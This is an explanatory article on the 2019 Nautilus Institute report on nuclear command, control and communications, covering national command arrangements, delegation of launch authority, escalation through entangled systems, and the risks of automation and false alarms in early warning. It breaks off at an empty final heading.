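# The 2019 Nautilus Institute Report "NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability" and Its Co-author Binoy Kampmark

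## What is the 2019 report, and whose views does it give?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, computers and links through which a country's leaders learn of an attack and order, or withhold, the use of nuclear weapons. In *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (2019), Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues summarised a closed two-day workshop on these systems, held for specialists at Stanford University in January 2019. Scholars had studied the American system closely for decades, but other countries' systems much less. The organisers wanted to compare them and to ask how automation, artificial intelligence, cyber attack and the systems' complexity might affect the risk of nuclear war.

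The report is easy to misread because four people signed it, but most of its content comes from remarks by others. The rules of the meeting forbade the authors to name the speakers.

### From a warning to an order

When a missile is launched from another continent, a satellite with infrared sensors detects the heat of its exhaust within about a minute. Some minutes later, a radar may also detect the missile itself. Computers combine the two readings to estimate the missile's track and likely point of impact, and officers at a warning centre decide whether it is an attack, a test or a fault. If they suspect an attack, they call the person who can authorise a nuclear strike, usually the head of state or government. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, and one from a submarine near the coast for much less, so the leader may have only a few minutes to decide.

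A leader who decides to fire proves their identity with a code, and a command centre puts the order into a short coded message. The centre sends it by several routes at once because the attack may already have cut some of them. Crews in silos, aircraft or submarines compare the message with codes they hold, and launch only if the two match. If the leader decides against firing, or never decides, the same network has to keep those crews waiting. Not every country has the whole chain. Hayes and colleagues note that North Korea lacks long-range early warning.

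Positive control ensures that nuclear weapons work when the proper authority orders their use, and negative control ensures that nobody uses them without such an order. Specialists call this pair of requirements the always-never problem, and measures that help with one can hurt the other. A coded lock on a warhead stops a thief or a rogue officer from using it, but also stops a loyal crew that never received the code. Letting officers in the field fire on their own authority protects against a severed link to the capital, but means more people could fire by mistake. Warning systems can also err, either by warning of an attack when none is under way (a false positive) or when the sensors or officers miss a real attack (a false negative).

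Strategic stability, the other half of the title, is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. NC3 can strengthen or weaken it. If a first strike could destroy a state's command network, the network is a tempting target, and the state may feel pressed to fire before losing it. A network that would survive makes retaliation likely, which removes much of the incentive to strike first. In the workshop's prospectus, reprinted as an appendix, the organisers attribute both effects to the Cold War systems and recall that both superpowers had false alarms that could have ended in war. Elsewhere in the report, Hayes and colleagues write that stability is a less meaningful concept now that states face several adversaries and non-state groups. They still use the term but do not formally define it.

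### Stanford, January 2019

The workshop met on 22 and 23 January at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford. Three organisations convened it: the Nautilus Institute for Security and Sustainability, which runs a publishing network on peace and security in Asia; the Preventive Defense Project, a Stanford programme; and Technology for Global Security, a group concerned with how new technologies affect international security. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation paid for it. The organisers planned the first day around profiles of national systems and the theory of controlling nuclear weapons, and the second mostly around the American system, along with lessons from other complex operations such as the electricity grid. Participants included lawyers, historians, engineers, computer scientists and people who had worked inside nuclear command. Government agencies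 sent observers.

Everyone spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, who opened the meeting, reminded participants of the rule after explaining that scholars outside the classified world depend on serving and retired officers willing to share what they know.

The report came when the United States was spending more than $5 billion a year on modernising its NC3. In November 2018 General John Hyten, then head of the command that runs American nuclear forces, had written to ask for ideas about its next generation. Hayes gave three reasons for looking at the whole world rather than only at the United States.

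He began by saying that researchers still needed up-to-date profiles of each national system. He insisted that these systems are cultural and institutional at their core as well as technical, so no single discipline can describe them.

Hayes's next reason was strategic stability, which he thought NC3 might affect in three ways. It may strengthen deterrence, or dissuading an attack. His example was the Cold War hardening of command posts against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, which he thought had changed how each superpower saw the other's forces. It may also support compellence, or using a threat to make an adversary do something. He judged this harder and more dangerous than deterrence, and pointed to 28 years of threats between North Korea and the United States. Finally, it may reassure, as do hotlines and treaty clauses under which each side leaves the other's monitoring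 satellites alone. Hayes rightly qualified most of these effects with "arguably", and he conceded that even participants in a confrontation struggle to separate the effects of NC3 from those of the rest of a country's forces.

The last reason was that the systems share problems and might share remedies. Hayes suggested a common vocabulary for the people who run them, more and better hotlines, and a code of conduct similar to a 2002 code on missile proliferation that 138 states had joined.

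Hayes also told the participants about earlier writers, whom he called the "NC3 originals". Desmond Ball had asked in 1981 whether anyone could control a nuclear war once it began. Paul Bracken and Bruce Blair wrote their dissertations on the command of nuclear forces in the early 1980s and turned them into books. Elizabeth Paté-Cornell modelled the reliability of the American system in 1985, and two years later Ashton Carter, John Steinbruner and Charles Zraket edited *Managing Nuclear Operations*, which Hayes called the benchmark volume. He also included Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and Vladimir Yarynich's 2003 study of the Soviet side, almost unknown in the West. Hayes credited these writers with the wide acceptance that nobody could keep a nuclear war under control. He and his colleagues repeat in their summary that such independent work had a major impact on policy. That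 may well be so, but neither the speech nor the summary gives an example of a decision that the books changed.

### Nine, fourteen, fifteen and ten

The report contains several counts of NC3 systems, which are consistent but cover different sets of states. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey have none of their own but take part in NATO's arrangements for American bombs in Europe, which brings the number of systems in operation to fourteen. South Africa built a small arsenal and later dismantled it, and including its former system brings the number worth studying to fifteen.

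The figure of fourteen is debatable. Hayes and colleagues explain that in Turkey's case, the United States keeps control of the bombs while Turkey is responsible for the airbases. A host like Turkey takes part in nuclear operations but cannot start a nuclear war on its own, and the workshop's prospectus lists only the nine nuclear-armed states as having NC3 systems.

The authors write that the workshop covered ten of the fifteen countries but do not name them. The ten are fairly clearly the nine armed states and Turkey, since the authors' list of 29 papers for separate publication includes one on each. Coverage was uneven. Judging by its title, the Russian paper is about early warning of ballistic missiles, and the other four NATO hosts have no paper. The report gives South Africa a paragraph, which the authors drew from a published history.

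"System" can also mean a component within a larger NC3 system, which can confuse a reader who moves between the body of the report and its notes. Even the American system, the best documented in the world, had no agreed list of these components. General Robin Rand, who led the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, counted 107 in 2017. Presenters at Stanford gave other totals, including 109 and one as high as 160.

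The number of attendees is also uncertain. The introduction mentions fifty experts, but the prospectus mentions about thirty, plus observers. The organisers wrote the prospectus in the future tense, evidently before the event, so the larger figure may include the observers or people who joined late. The 29 papers have thirty authors in total, which fits the lower figure for invited experts.

### Four signatures and many voices

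Technology for Global Security published its own edition of *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019), dated 6 May, a day after the Nautilus edition. Its cover lists authors from each of the three convening bodies: Peter Hayes and Binoy Kampmark under the Nautilus Institute, Philip Reiner under Technology for Global Security, and Deborah Gordon under the Preventive Defense Project. The order of names does not show who wrote what, since Hayes is first on the cover and Reiner is first in a heading two pages later.

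"The rapporteur and the conveners" say they prepared the text and bear sole responsibility for it. Neither edition names the rapporteur, the person who takes the record of a meeting, so Kampmark's share in the drafting is unknown. Both publishers add that the views are not necessarily their official position. Some participants helped with the copy editing, so they must have seen at least part of the text before publication, but that does not mean they endorsed it.

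Separating the authors' opinions from those they heard takes some care, though the wording often helps. "One participant" feared that modernisation would add dangerous complexity, and "some" thought the Pentagon was taking cheap shortcuts. A "consensus", which the authors place "at the most senior level", held that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. The authors took no vote and give no head counts, so readers cannot tell how many people "some" refers to.

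It is harder to tell whose view a statement gives when the report attributes it to no one. According to an endnote, anything without another reference is based on the workshop discussion, so a sentence that names no speaker may still be a participant's remark. When Hayes and colleagues write that "it was a relief to hear" that new systems could be simpler than old ones, a reader cannot tell whether the authors or the workshop participants were relieved. It is safest to credit the authors with the selection and summary, and the unnamed participants with the opinions the text assigns to them. Each of the 29 workshop papers is signed, so its views can be attributed to its author.

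### Kampmark's own writing

Kampmark comes from outside the technical study of nuclear command. *Binoy Kampmark*, his staff profile at RMIT University in Melbourne, lists him as a Senior Lecturer in the School of Global, Urban and Social Studies, though its heading has "Lecturer". He teaches on a degree in legal and dispute studies, and his work combines law, international relations and history, on subjects such as war, diplomacy, refugees and terrorism. He studied at Cambridge as a Commonwealth Scholar, won a prize in 2007 for an article on forced migration, and writes a great deal for the general press. The profile does not list nuclear command or artificial intelligence among his interests.

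Kampmark gave his own opinion of nuclear weapons in a column published by the New Zealand site Scoop around the 75th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, in August 2020. He defends the United Nations Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, and asks why it has made so little progress. Citing the disarmament diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, he describes two camps that profess the same goal. The nuclear-armed states and their allies want security before disarmament, while the other states want a ban first and then gradual implementation. By then, 43 countries had ratified the treaty, but no nuclear-armed state had joined.

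Kampmark directs his anger at US allies that have no nuclear weapons of their own. Japan and Australia rely on extended deterrence, an armed state's promise to protect an ally with its nuclear weapons, and he calls this a fable. He contrasts the Japanese government's refusal to sign the ban treaty with the appeals of the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. For Australia, he relies on government documents that campaigners obtained under freedom-of-information law. They show officials resisting a ban at a UN working group in 2016 and staying in close touch with Washington, which had boycotted the talks. He reports fairly enough the opposing argument that the treaty would not remove a single weapon and does not address the security conditions these countries face, but he answers it mostly with scorn. He does not argue that Japan or Australia would be safer without the American promise, and a defender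 of deterrence would press him on that point.

The report's starting point is quite different from the column's. Hayes and colleagues treat NC3 as essential to deterrence and therefore want it to be reliable. They mention the ban treaty only in passing, as a source of political pressure that might make nuclear-armed states more careful about the law. Attributing the workshop's opinions to Kampmark would badly misrepresent him. His signed work on artificial intelligence or military technology is harder to find. The columns listed with ScheerPost's *A Ceasefire in Name Only* cover Gaza, the war in Ukraine and the Israeli-made spyware Pegasus.

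### What the method could not reach

Anonymity let contributors speak candidly, but it also prevents readers from checking what they said. A claim that morale at American nuclear bases has recovered carries different weight coming from a commander, a visiting scholar or a contractor, and the report gives no way to tell which of them made it. The report also contains small errors, such as dating the attempted coup in Turkey to 2015, although the article it cites on the coup appeared in July 2016, days after the event.

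Because NC3 systems are secret, most researchers study them from outside, and Hayes and colleagues accept that their own claims must therefore be modest. They add that insiders often do not know the open literature, especially on their adversaries. They suspect that the known near misses are only a fraction of the real number, which is plausible, though nobody can test it without the archives. They propose a shared, multilingual digital reading room and oral histories from operators who have kept quiet for fear of prosecution.

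"NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability" acknowledges only in its conclusions that the workshop dealt mainly with command and control and "did not address communications-related issues in any depth". Participants said much more about the leader who decides and the officers who receive the order than about the radios, cables and satellites in between.

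## How do national nuclear command systems differ, and when do they make war more likely?

Nuclear-armed states differ in who may order a strike and in how soon other people gain the means to carry one out. A submarine commander, for example, may have everything needed to fire a missile but no authority to fire it without an order. In the workshop paper *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, Narang (2019) estimated when each state would hand over the means to launch.

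The table below puts Narang's estimates beside the country profiles by Hayes and colleagues. All entries describe the situation in 2019. Two other workshop papers add detail on Asia. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, drew on Chinese military textbooks, histories and newspapers. Khan (2019), a former brigadier in Pakistan's army, wrote about Pakistan in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*.

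| State | Who could order use | When others gain the means to fire | What outsiders did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President alone | Partly in peacetime | Whether officers would refuse an order |
| Russia | Not covered | Not covered | The report deals only with early warning |
| China | Top party and military leaders | Very late, probably with the launch order | Arrangements for submarines |
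| United Kingdom | Prime minister | In peacetime, aboard submarines | What the prime minister's letters say |
| France | President | Probably in peacetime | How orders reach submarines |
| India | Political Council, chaired by the prime minister | Possibly early in a crisis | The alternative chains of command |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister; the army in practice | Early in a crisis, for some weapons | Locks and standing orders |
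| Israel | Prime minister and close associates | Perhaps in mid-war, if at all | Arrangements for submarines |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Probably early in a crisis | Who decides if Kim cannot |

The Russian row is nearly empty because the discussion was about the country's largely automated early warning. Hayes and colleagues don't say who orders a Russian launch or how, which is a serious gap because Russia's arsenal rivals the American one.

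Authority is as concentrated in Britain as anywhere. Only the prime minister, or a deputy the prime minister nominates, can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the armed forces have no formal part in the decision. Yet according to Narang, each missile submarine carries all the information its crew needs to launch. Each prime minister writes a letter to the submarine commanders, who open it only after completing a series of complex procedures. Nobody but the prime minister knows its contents. Submarines carry all of Britain's nuclear weapons, which keeps the system simple.

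France is harder to describe. Hayes and colleagues outline a system that needs three people, with the president holding half the codes, but their account seems garbled. They give the head of the armed forces the title *chef d'état-major particulier*, which belongs to the president's private chief of staff, whom they list separately. Participants did not know how many options a French president has. Some thought the president's nuclear briefcase held a sophisticated coding machine, while others thought the question hardly mattered. French officials also have a reason to say little, since admitting flaws could make retaliation look less certain.

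In India, a small circle of civilians, scientists and officers knows the details of the nuclear command system, and most of the military has felt shut out. A 2003 government statement reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the Political Council but also mentions "alternate chains of command" for retaliation, without describing them. Israel tries to keep its nuclear programme in civilian hands, which is hard to reconcile with putting weapons on naval submarines. Some participants warned against any guessing about North Korea's system.

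Turkey hosts American nuclear bombs and has a highly centralised military, but its officers used WhatsApp to coordinate the 2016 coup attempt, which the report misdates. South Africa's former system had the most checks. No single government body could assemble a weapon, and the president had to send a further order to the air base before anyone could use one.

### When leaders let go

Specialists call a system assertive if top leaders keep the power to use nuclear weapons, and delegative if they pass some of that power to officers in the field. Hayes and colleagues record the view that this division is "simply too rigid". A state may hold all control centrally in peacetime but delegate some control once fighting starts. It may keep physical locks on its land-based missiles but not on those at sea. In a crisis, nervous commanders may also delegate sooner than they had planned. Pakistan illustrates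 the difficulty, since the report describes it as leaning towards assertive control in one passage and refers to its "delegative structures" in another.

Narang makes this argument at length, and his wording is so close to the report's that the passage probably draws on his paper. He argues that every state delegates eventually, because someone other than the leader has to fire the weapon, and that the timing depends on what the weapons are for. A state that wants only to punish a nuclear attack can wait until after the attack, provided its communications survive, but one that wants to stop an invading army needs usable weapons near the front before it loses contact with them.

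Israel had a different purpose in 1973. As Syrian tanks advanced, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan reportedly ordered a check of nuclear delivery systems, expecting the United States to notice and hoping it would send conventional arms. Henry Kissinger denied that this had forced the United States to act. Narang's main example of a move in mid-war is this case, although he doubts that Dayan gave anyone the ability to fire.

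The United States delegated much earlier. During the Cold War, its submarine crews and many of its airborne bomber crews could fire without hearing from Washington. Its short-range weapons in Europe had few safeguards until the 1960s, when it added coded locks known as permissive action links.

### Pakistan from peace to war

In 2019 Pakistan's prime minister chaired the National Command Authority, a body of ministers and commanders with the final say on nuclear use. Khan's paper leaves little doubt that the military held the real power. The Strategic Plans Division, a headquarters led by a three-star general, planned operations, guarded the weapons and prepared the policies that prime ministers approved. In peacetime it stored warheads separately from their missiles, under tight central control.

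India's larger army strains that arrangement. After a ten-month standoff in 2001 and 2002, Indian planners refined an idea called Cold Start, a fast, limited invasion that would end before Pakistan reached the point of using nuclear weapons. Pakistan responded in 2011 with Nasr, a missile with a range of only 60 to 70 kilometres. Nasr therefore has to be near the fighting, so Pakistan's army would probably move it out of storage when Indian forces began to mobilise.

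Khan sets out three options for that moment. Pakistan could leave its weapons where they are, which would be safest but would weaken deterrence. It could scatter the parts and assemble them only on orders, but a surprise attack might come first. Khan thinks this option highly unlikely. Or it could send out complete weapons with partial pre-delegation, meaning standing instructions that tell field commanders what to do if they lose touch with the capital. Khan expects the system to lean towards this option.

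Narang describes how a war with India could disperse control over Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A retired Indian nuclear commander has suggested that India would try to block Pakistan's communications. If India succeeded, each brigadier with a Nasr battery would have to judge alone whether the advancing army threatened the country's existence, and Pakistan might then have ten red lines instead of one. Any submarine carrying nuclear weapons would have to leave port before Indian forces gathered outside, and its crew would then have the means to fire them. Pakistan could keep its long-range missiles on land under central control for longer, so it could be delegative with some weapons and assertive with others at the same time.

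Pakistani officials insist that central control would hold throughout. One participant at Stanford thought it might hold until the moment of firing, but Hayes and colleagues add that this was "deemed operationally impossible", without saying who thought so. Central control depends heavily on whether the weapons are locked. Khan believes Pakistani warheads probably have built-in codes, which the Strategic Plans Division would release only after the National Command Authority had approved the weapons' use. If so, a brigadier without the code could not fire, even if standing instructions allowed it. Narang suspects that an assembled Nasr has few such barriers. Outsiders cannot confirm either view, and Narang's account of Pakistan relies partly on Khan's earlier work, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

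### China since 2019

In 2019 China was the clearest example of late delegation. Cunningham wrote that the party's top leaders and the Central Military Commission had to approve even a higher state of alert. Warheads were stored away from the missiles, in a depot tunnelled into a mountain in Shaanxi province. She found no evidence that leaders had passed launch authority down the chain in case they were killed. If communications failed, officers could carry orders to the missile units in person. Chinese leaders had accepted that these arrangements made their weapons easier to destroy, because they cared more about control.

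Cunningham expected China to need about another decade before satellites could warn it of a missile attack and it could launch on warning, or fire back before the incoming missiles land. China now seems to have moved faster than that. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles meant for a rapid counterstrike, and in December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. The Department describes this as progress towards launch on warning and expects China to keep refining the capability through the decade.

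A state cannot launch within minutes if its warheads are stored in a mountain, away from its missiles. A loaded silo may hold a missile without a warhead, but China could hardly fire before an incoming strike lands unless it stopped keeping warheads and missiles apart, as Cunningham described, at least for some missiles and at least in a crisis. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, accordingly treats the sensors and the chain of command as better evidence of a change in doctrine than the number of warheads.

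That number has nonetheless grown quickly. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, put it at about 600, with more in production. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, notes that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 but sees continuity in the strategy. Zhang reads Chinese sources as showing that leaders have always sized the force to the main adversary of the day, formerly the Soviet Union. In China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026), a defence ministry spokesperson repeated that China will not use nuclear weapons first and keeps only the minimum it needs.

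These positions are partly compatible, since a state can prepare to retaliate faster without planning to strike first. But if a false alarm led it to retaliate against an attack that never happened, it would be striking first. Cunningham had already found Chinese strategists divided over launch on warning because of this risk, and over whether the practice fitted the no-first-use policy.

It is also unclear how China controls the use of its nuclear weapons at sea. An officer cannot deliver orders in person to a submarine on patrol, so Cunningham thought Chinese leaders might have to consider delegating authority to crews. A Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific in July 2026, according to Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026). The test is evidence that the weapon works, but it does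 not show who has the authority to fire it.

All of this rests on what outsiders can see. A comment in The Washington Times (2019) praised Cunningham's research but called the mainstream view it summarised "almost certainly wrong", arguing that Beijing hides its nuclear plans behind disinformation. This is a fair warning and applies to most of the table above, but the comment does not provide a better account.

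### One leader or several

Hayes and colleagues list command by a single person among the problems that need "immediate policy attention", citing past near misses and anecdotes of irrational leaders. Some participants wanted a check on the American president, who can order a strike at any time. Officers could refuse the order at their own legal risk, but they cannot veto it. Some felt they were back in 1974, when defence secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told officers to check with him before acting on unusual orders from Richard Nixon.

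One proposal was countersigning, in which an order is valid only if a second person approves it. "NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability" mentions a variant of the French system and concedes that it would dilute the leader's power "only modestly". Opponents replied that every extra person slows a decision that may have to be made in minutes, and might give it to someone even less rational. The body of the report finds no clearly preferable option, a much weaker conclusion than its summary's call for urgent action.

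How much delay matters depends on whether a state has to fire before the incoming missiles land. If it can absorb the attack and answer later, it has time for a second signature. Hayes and colleagues write that rethinking what NC3 is for would almost certainly give launch under attack a lower priority, except during a long crisis. That would remove much of the case against countersigning, but not all of it, because an attacker could still block retaliation by killing either of the two people who must agree.

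Participants also worried more about a badly informed leader than a mad one. Requiring a second person to approve a launch is a weaker safeguard against a badly informed leader, because that person may be looking at the same false warning. It would help most against a leader who orders a launch without any warning of an attack.

### What an adversary sees

Peter Hayes described three effects in his opening talk (deterrence, compellence and reassurance) and gave the most detail on deterrence. He argued that an adversary is more likely to be deterred if it believes that a state can fire or hold back its weapons, rarely misreads warnings, can signal its intentions, and can still retaliate after being attacked. Reassurance can calm allies and third parties as well as adversaries, but it weakens as arms control treaties lapse.

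Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, explains why coercion requires a more capable command system than retaliation does. A state that wants only to retaliate needs enough surviving communications to send a simple order to strike targets chosen in advance. Pakistan, North Korea and Russia, he argues, also rely on nuclear weapons to halt a stronger conventional opponent. To do that, their leaders must know, after days or weeks of bombing, what is happening on the battlefield and which of their own weapons survive. They must then plan a limited strike, transmit the order, judge the strike's effect and negotiate. Modest damage to the command system could make these tasks impossible even if the state could still carry out simple retaliation.

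### From a conventional strike to a nuclear one

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share satellites, radars, links or bases, so that an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, and Press both describe how entanglement could make a war nuclear when nobody meant it to be.

Escalation would begin with an ordinary military decision to attack the other side's satellites, radars or communications, either to blind its conventional forces or to cut them off from their commanders. Press notes that almost every major American operation since 1991 has opened this way. Acton says Russia and China have similar plans, and he calls such strikes "incidental attacks" when they also damage nuclear command. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, American defences shoot down short-range Russian missiles with conventional warheads,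 and Russia then attacks American satellites.

An attack on conventional military systems can also damage nuclear command because the two share equipment. Acton adds that cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American system with fewer backups. The United States has developed terminals that use extremely high frequency radio for both nuclear and conventional operations. The U.S. Department of Defense says China is probably developing jammers that work on those frequencies. An attempt to jam conventional communications could therefore block nuclear orders too.

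The side under attack now has to guess the attacker's motive. Anyone planning to destroy its nuclear weapons would also start with its command system, and would not need to disable it completely. As Press points out, a delay may be enough if it gives other weapons time to reach the missiles and bombers. Command sites are also few, and even the United States probably has only a few dozen critical ones, compared with hundreds of targets directly tied to its missiles, bombers and submarines. More accurate weapons and better sensors have made both kinds of target easier to find and hit, and poorer states have less money for mobile or hidden alternatives.

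A government that fears losing its arsenal can raise the alert level, move weapons out of storage or give field commanders permission to fire. Each step is meant defensively but can look to the other side like preparation for a nuclear attack. The other side may then strike first to prevent that attack, or the frightened government may use its weapons before it loses them.

Acton thought this would get worse if China adopted a launch-under-attack posture. If American strikes damaged China's warning satellites or radars, Chinese leaders might fear that they had to use their missiles or lose them. Writing in 2019, he expected China to adopt the posture only in a crisis, if at all. China has since added satellites and silos that make his scenario much more realistic.

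Cunningham's evidence partly supports the opposite view. She found that the command networks of China's nuclear and conventional missile units had become more separate, because regional commanders can direct conventional missiles but not nuclear ones. But the two kinds of unit still share bases, and the same radio towers may serve both attack submarines and submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Acton is mainly concerned with satellites and radars, so both could be right.

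Press would be surprised if a major conventional war in Korea did not turn nuclear. He considers the risk in the Baltic lower but "very worrisome", and thinks a war between the United States and China deserves serious study. These are judgements about hypothetical wars, and neither paper estimates the probability of the sequence. Acton also says he has not studied entanglement outside the American rivalries with Russia and China. However, Press credits the fear of escalation with helping to prevent a war in Europe during the Cold War, and Hayes and colleagues ask whether vulnerable NC3 might sometimes strengthen deterrence.

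### Why the systems stay entangled

Hayes and colleagues think states are unlikely to adopt the seemingly obvious remedy of separate equipment for nuclear and conventional forces, because there are good reasons of deterrence and defence to keep the two together. They do not explain those reasons, but the discussion and the workshop papers suggest some. Sharing equipment saves money. A satellite that detects the heat of a nuclear missile is also useful against conventional ones, and Acton expects it to become more so as states deploy long-range gliding weapons that ground radars can barely detect. A state might also mix its forces deliberately to make an enemy hesitate to attack either. Participants discussed this motive in China's case but doubted that it still applied.

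Separating nuclear from conventional command would not remove the danger. Press observes that an attacker may still mistake a nuclear command post for a conventional one, or kill a leader who has a role in both. Participants at Stanford wanted new American systems to share fewer functions, rather than none, and wanted engineers to address the problem when setting requirements, well before anyone buys equipment.

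The alternative is restraint in choosing targets. Bracken (2020) argues in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* that attacks on an enemy's communications increase the risk of uncontrolled escalation. The United States instead used its 2018 nuclear policy review to raise the possibility of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on its NC3. Acton considers this threat disproportionate and easy to dismiss as bluster. He would start by making military planners aware of how their strikes might look to an adversary.

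Acton uses the Baltic states to illustrate the military disadvantage of restraint. NATO keeps few troops there and plans to send reinforcements quickly, so in a war the United States would probably strike command sites deep inside Russia to buy time. A larger permanent force would reduce the need for those strikes, but Russia would certainly see it as a provocation.

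## What did the report say about automation, artificial intelligence and cyber attack?

Acton and Press describe governments that misread a real attack on their radars or satellites. Participants at Stanford also worried that, even without an enemy strike, errors could begin in the software that processes warnings and transmits orders.

Hayes and colleagues write that artificial intelligence might improve early warning by combining data from many sensors, and so strengthen strategic stability. But machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, was mostly untested outside controlled conditions in 2019. It could behave unpredictably in a real crisis and would give an enemy new weaknesses to exploit. One view at the workshop was that AI would very probably revolutionise military affairs, whatever it did for NC3. Participants repeatedly warned against hype, and Hayes and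 colleagues expected people, with their own failings, to remain part of any such system for the foreseeable future.

"NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability" acknowledges that no clear set of relationships was found among these points. It also rarely specifies which job a program would do. A general judgement about AI covers both software that predicts when a radio needs repair and software that alerts a president that an attack has begun, although the first is much less dangerous.

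### China and the missed attack

Most of the warnings about AI came up in the discussion of China. The United States had to fit new technology to decades-old equipment, while China had a simpler network and could build AI and quantum communications into it early. Participants thought China might do so without clearly understanding the weaknesses it was adding. They saw evidence that China already used such technologies to combine intelligence and improve remote sensing, but they did not know whether it wanted full automation. Elsewhere, Hayes and colleagues mention that China may soon introduce "auto-dispatch", but they do not explain the term.

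Kania (2019), in the workshop paper *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, drew on Chinese military textbooks, commentaries and technical publications. Xi Jinping had called on the armed forces to speed up "intelligentization", the military's term for adopting AI. At an air show in late 2018, a Chinese electronics company exhibited radar and satellite warning systems that it claimed could share data in real time, though it published few technical details. Kania calls her findings initial indicators of what the military was exploring or might choose.

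Kania's more useful point is that Chinese strategists worry about a surprise attack that their sensors miss, because they see their country as the weaker side. She says they seem less concerned about false positives than the American and Russian militaries are, and have less experience of them. AI might reduce both kinds of error by giving commanders a fuller picture, but it might also introduce new ones, especially if an enemy corrupted the data or tampered with the hardware.

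Any warning system involves a choice about how much evidence should trigger an alarm. A state that mainly fears missing an attack will tend to accept weaker evidence, and so will get more false alarms. China's progress towards launch on warning leaves its leaders less time to discover that an alarm is false.

### Russia's automatic warning

Russia had already automated much of its missile warning. Ryabikhin, a researcher and former member of the Soviet air force, explains the design in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019). Algorithms interpret the data from satellites and radars, generate the warning message and set the level of threat. The designers originally planned a visual channel through which an operator would also assess the satellite data, but removed it. They argued that highly qualified specialists write, test and improve the algorithm, whereas an operator has less training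 and may be affected by emotion. The operator now reports over a separate line that an automatic warning has gone out, and can argue that it is a mistake and should go no further.

Ryabikhin's own list of possible malfunctions weakens the designers' case. Programmers base the algorithms on models of what an enemy might do, and they cannot foresee every emergency, natural event or foreign missile. The sun, for example, caused problems for the algorithm for some time. Because an algorithm is limited by what its programmers know, an operator with other information might do better in an unfamiliar situation. Ryabikhin accepts that the process is impossible without people and wants operators to train for unusual events. But he writes that they rarely need to make a decision, so they get little practice at overruling the machine.

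Automatic warning is different from automatic launch. Ryabikhin explains who can authorise a Russian strike, which Hayes and colleagues do not. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a portable terminal, and at least two of them must provide a code to give permission.

Russia also has a backup called Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, in case an attack destroys the normal chain of command. It launches rockets that transmit the firing order in flight to the surviving missiles. Ryabikhin repeats an unconfirmed claim that artificial intelligence software runs the central part of this system. A reader commenting on Ryabikhin's paper disputes this, quoting a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich. Yarynich described a crew in a hardened command centre who could send the order only if the leadership had given preliminary authorisation, the crew had lost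 all contact with the leadership, and several types of sensor had detected nuclear explosions. The commenter adds that Yarynich helped design the Soviet command system and had argued against full automation. Kania also writes that Perimeter kept a human in the loop. Yarynich's account is far more specific than the rumours about AI, but the system may have changed since he wrote it.

### How much to believe an alarm

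False alarms have led to military preparations. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that on 9 November 1979 the North American warning system reported an imminent nuclear attack. American bombers and missiles went on full alert, and the emergency command aircraft took off. Three more malfunctions set off the American warning system within months.

Workshop participants saw a demonstration of a False Positives Calculator, which Hayes and colleagues connect with Sam Savage, author of *The Flaw of Averages*. Savage's workshop paper was to cover false positives in early warning. The discussion focused on people's tendency to underestimate how often an alarm is false.

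Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why this matters. The following numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real system. Suppose that sensors detect 99% of attacks, and that in a given period without an attack they have a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm. If *p* is the probability of an attack before the alarm, the probability afterwards is:

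0.99*p* ÷ [0.99*p* + 0.0001(1 − *p*)]

In quiet times, *p* might be one in a million. Out of a billion such periods, 1,000 would contain an attack, and the sensors would detect 990 of them. They would also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would mean a real attack. In a severe crisis, *p* might be one in 100. Out of a million such periods, 10,000 would contain an attack. The sensors would detect 9,900 of them and raise only 99 false alarms, so about 99% of alarms would mean a real attack.

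The sensors are equally good in both cases, but the likelihood of an attack before the alarm differs. Leaders have to estimate that likelihood, perhaps while frightened and short of time. If they put it at 1 in 100 when it is 1 in a million, they will be almost certain that an attack is happening when it almost certainly is not. RAND analysts studied false alarms as one of three routes to an inadvertent nuclear war, and found no method that the United States consistently used to assess the risk of such a war.

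A crisis may also make the sensors less reliable, for example if an enemy interferes with them. If the chance of a false alarm rose to 1 in 100, an alarm in the severe crisis would be no more likely to be real than false.

A second sensor helps a great deal. If a satellite and a radar each had the original error rates and both raised the alarm in quiet times, the probability of an attack would rise from 1% to about 99%. But this assumes that their errors are independent. A fault in shared software, or an intruder with access to both, could make both wrong at the same time.

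### Accidents with no broken part

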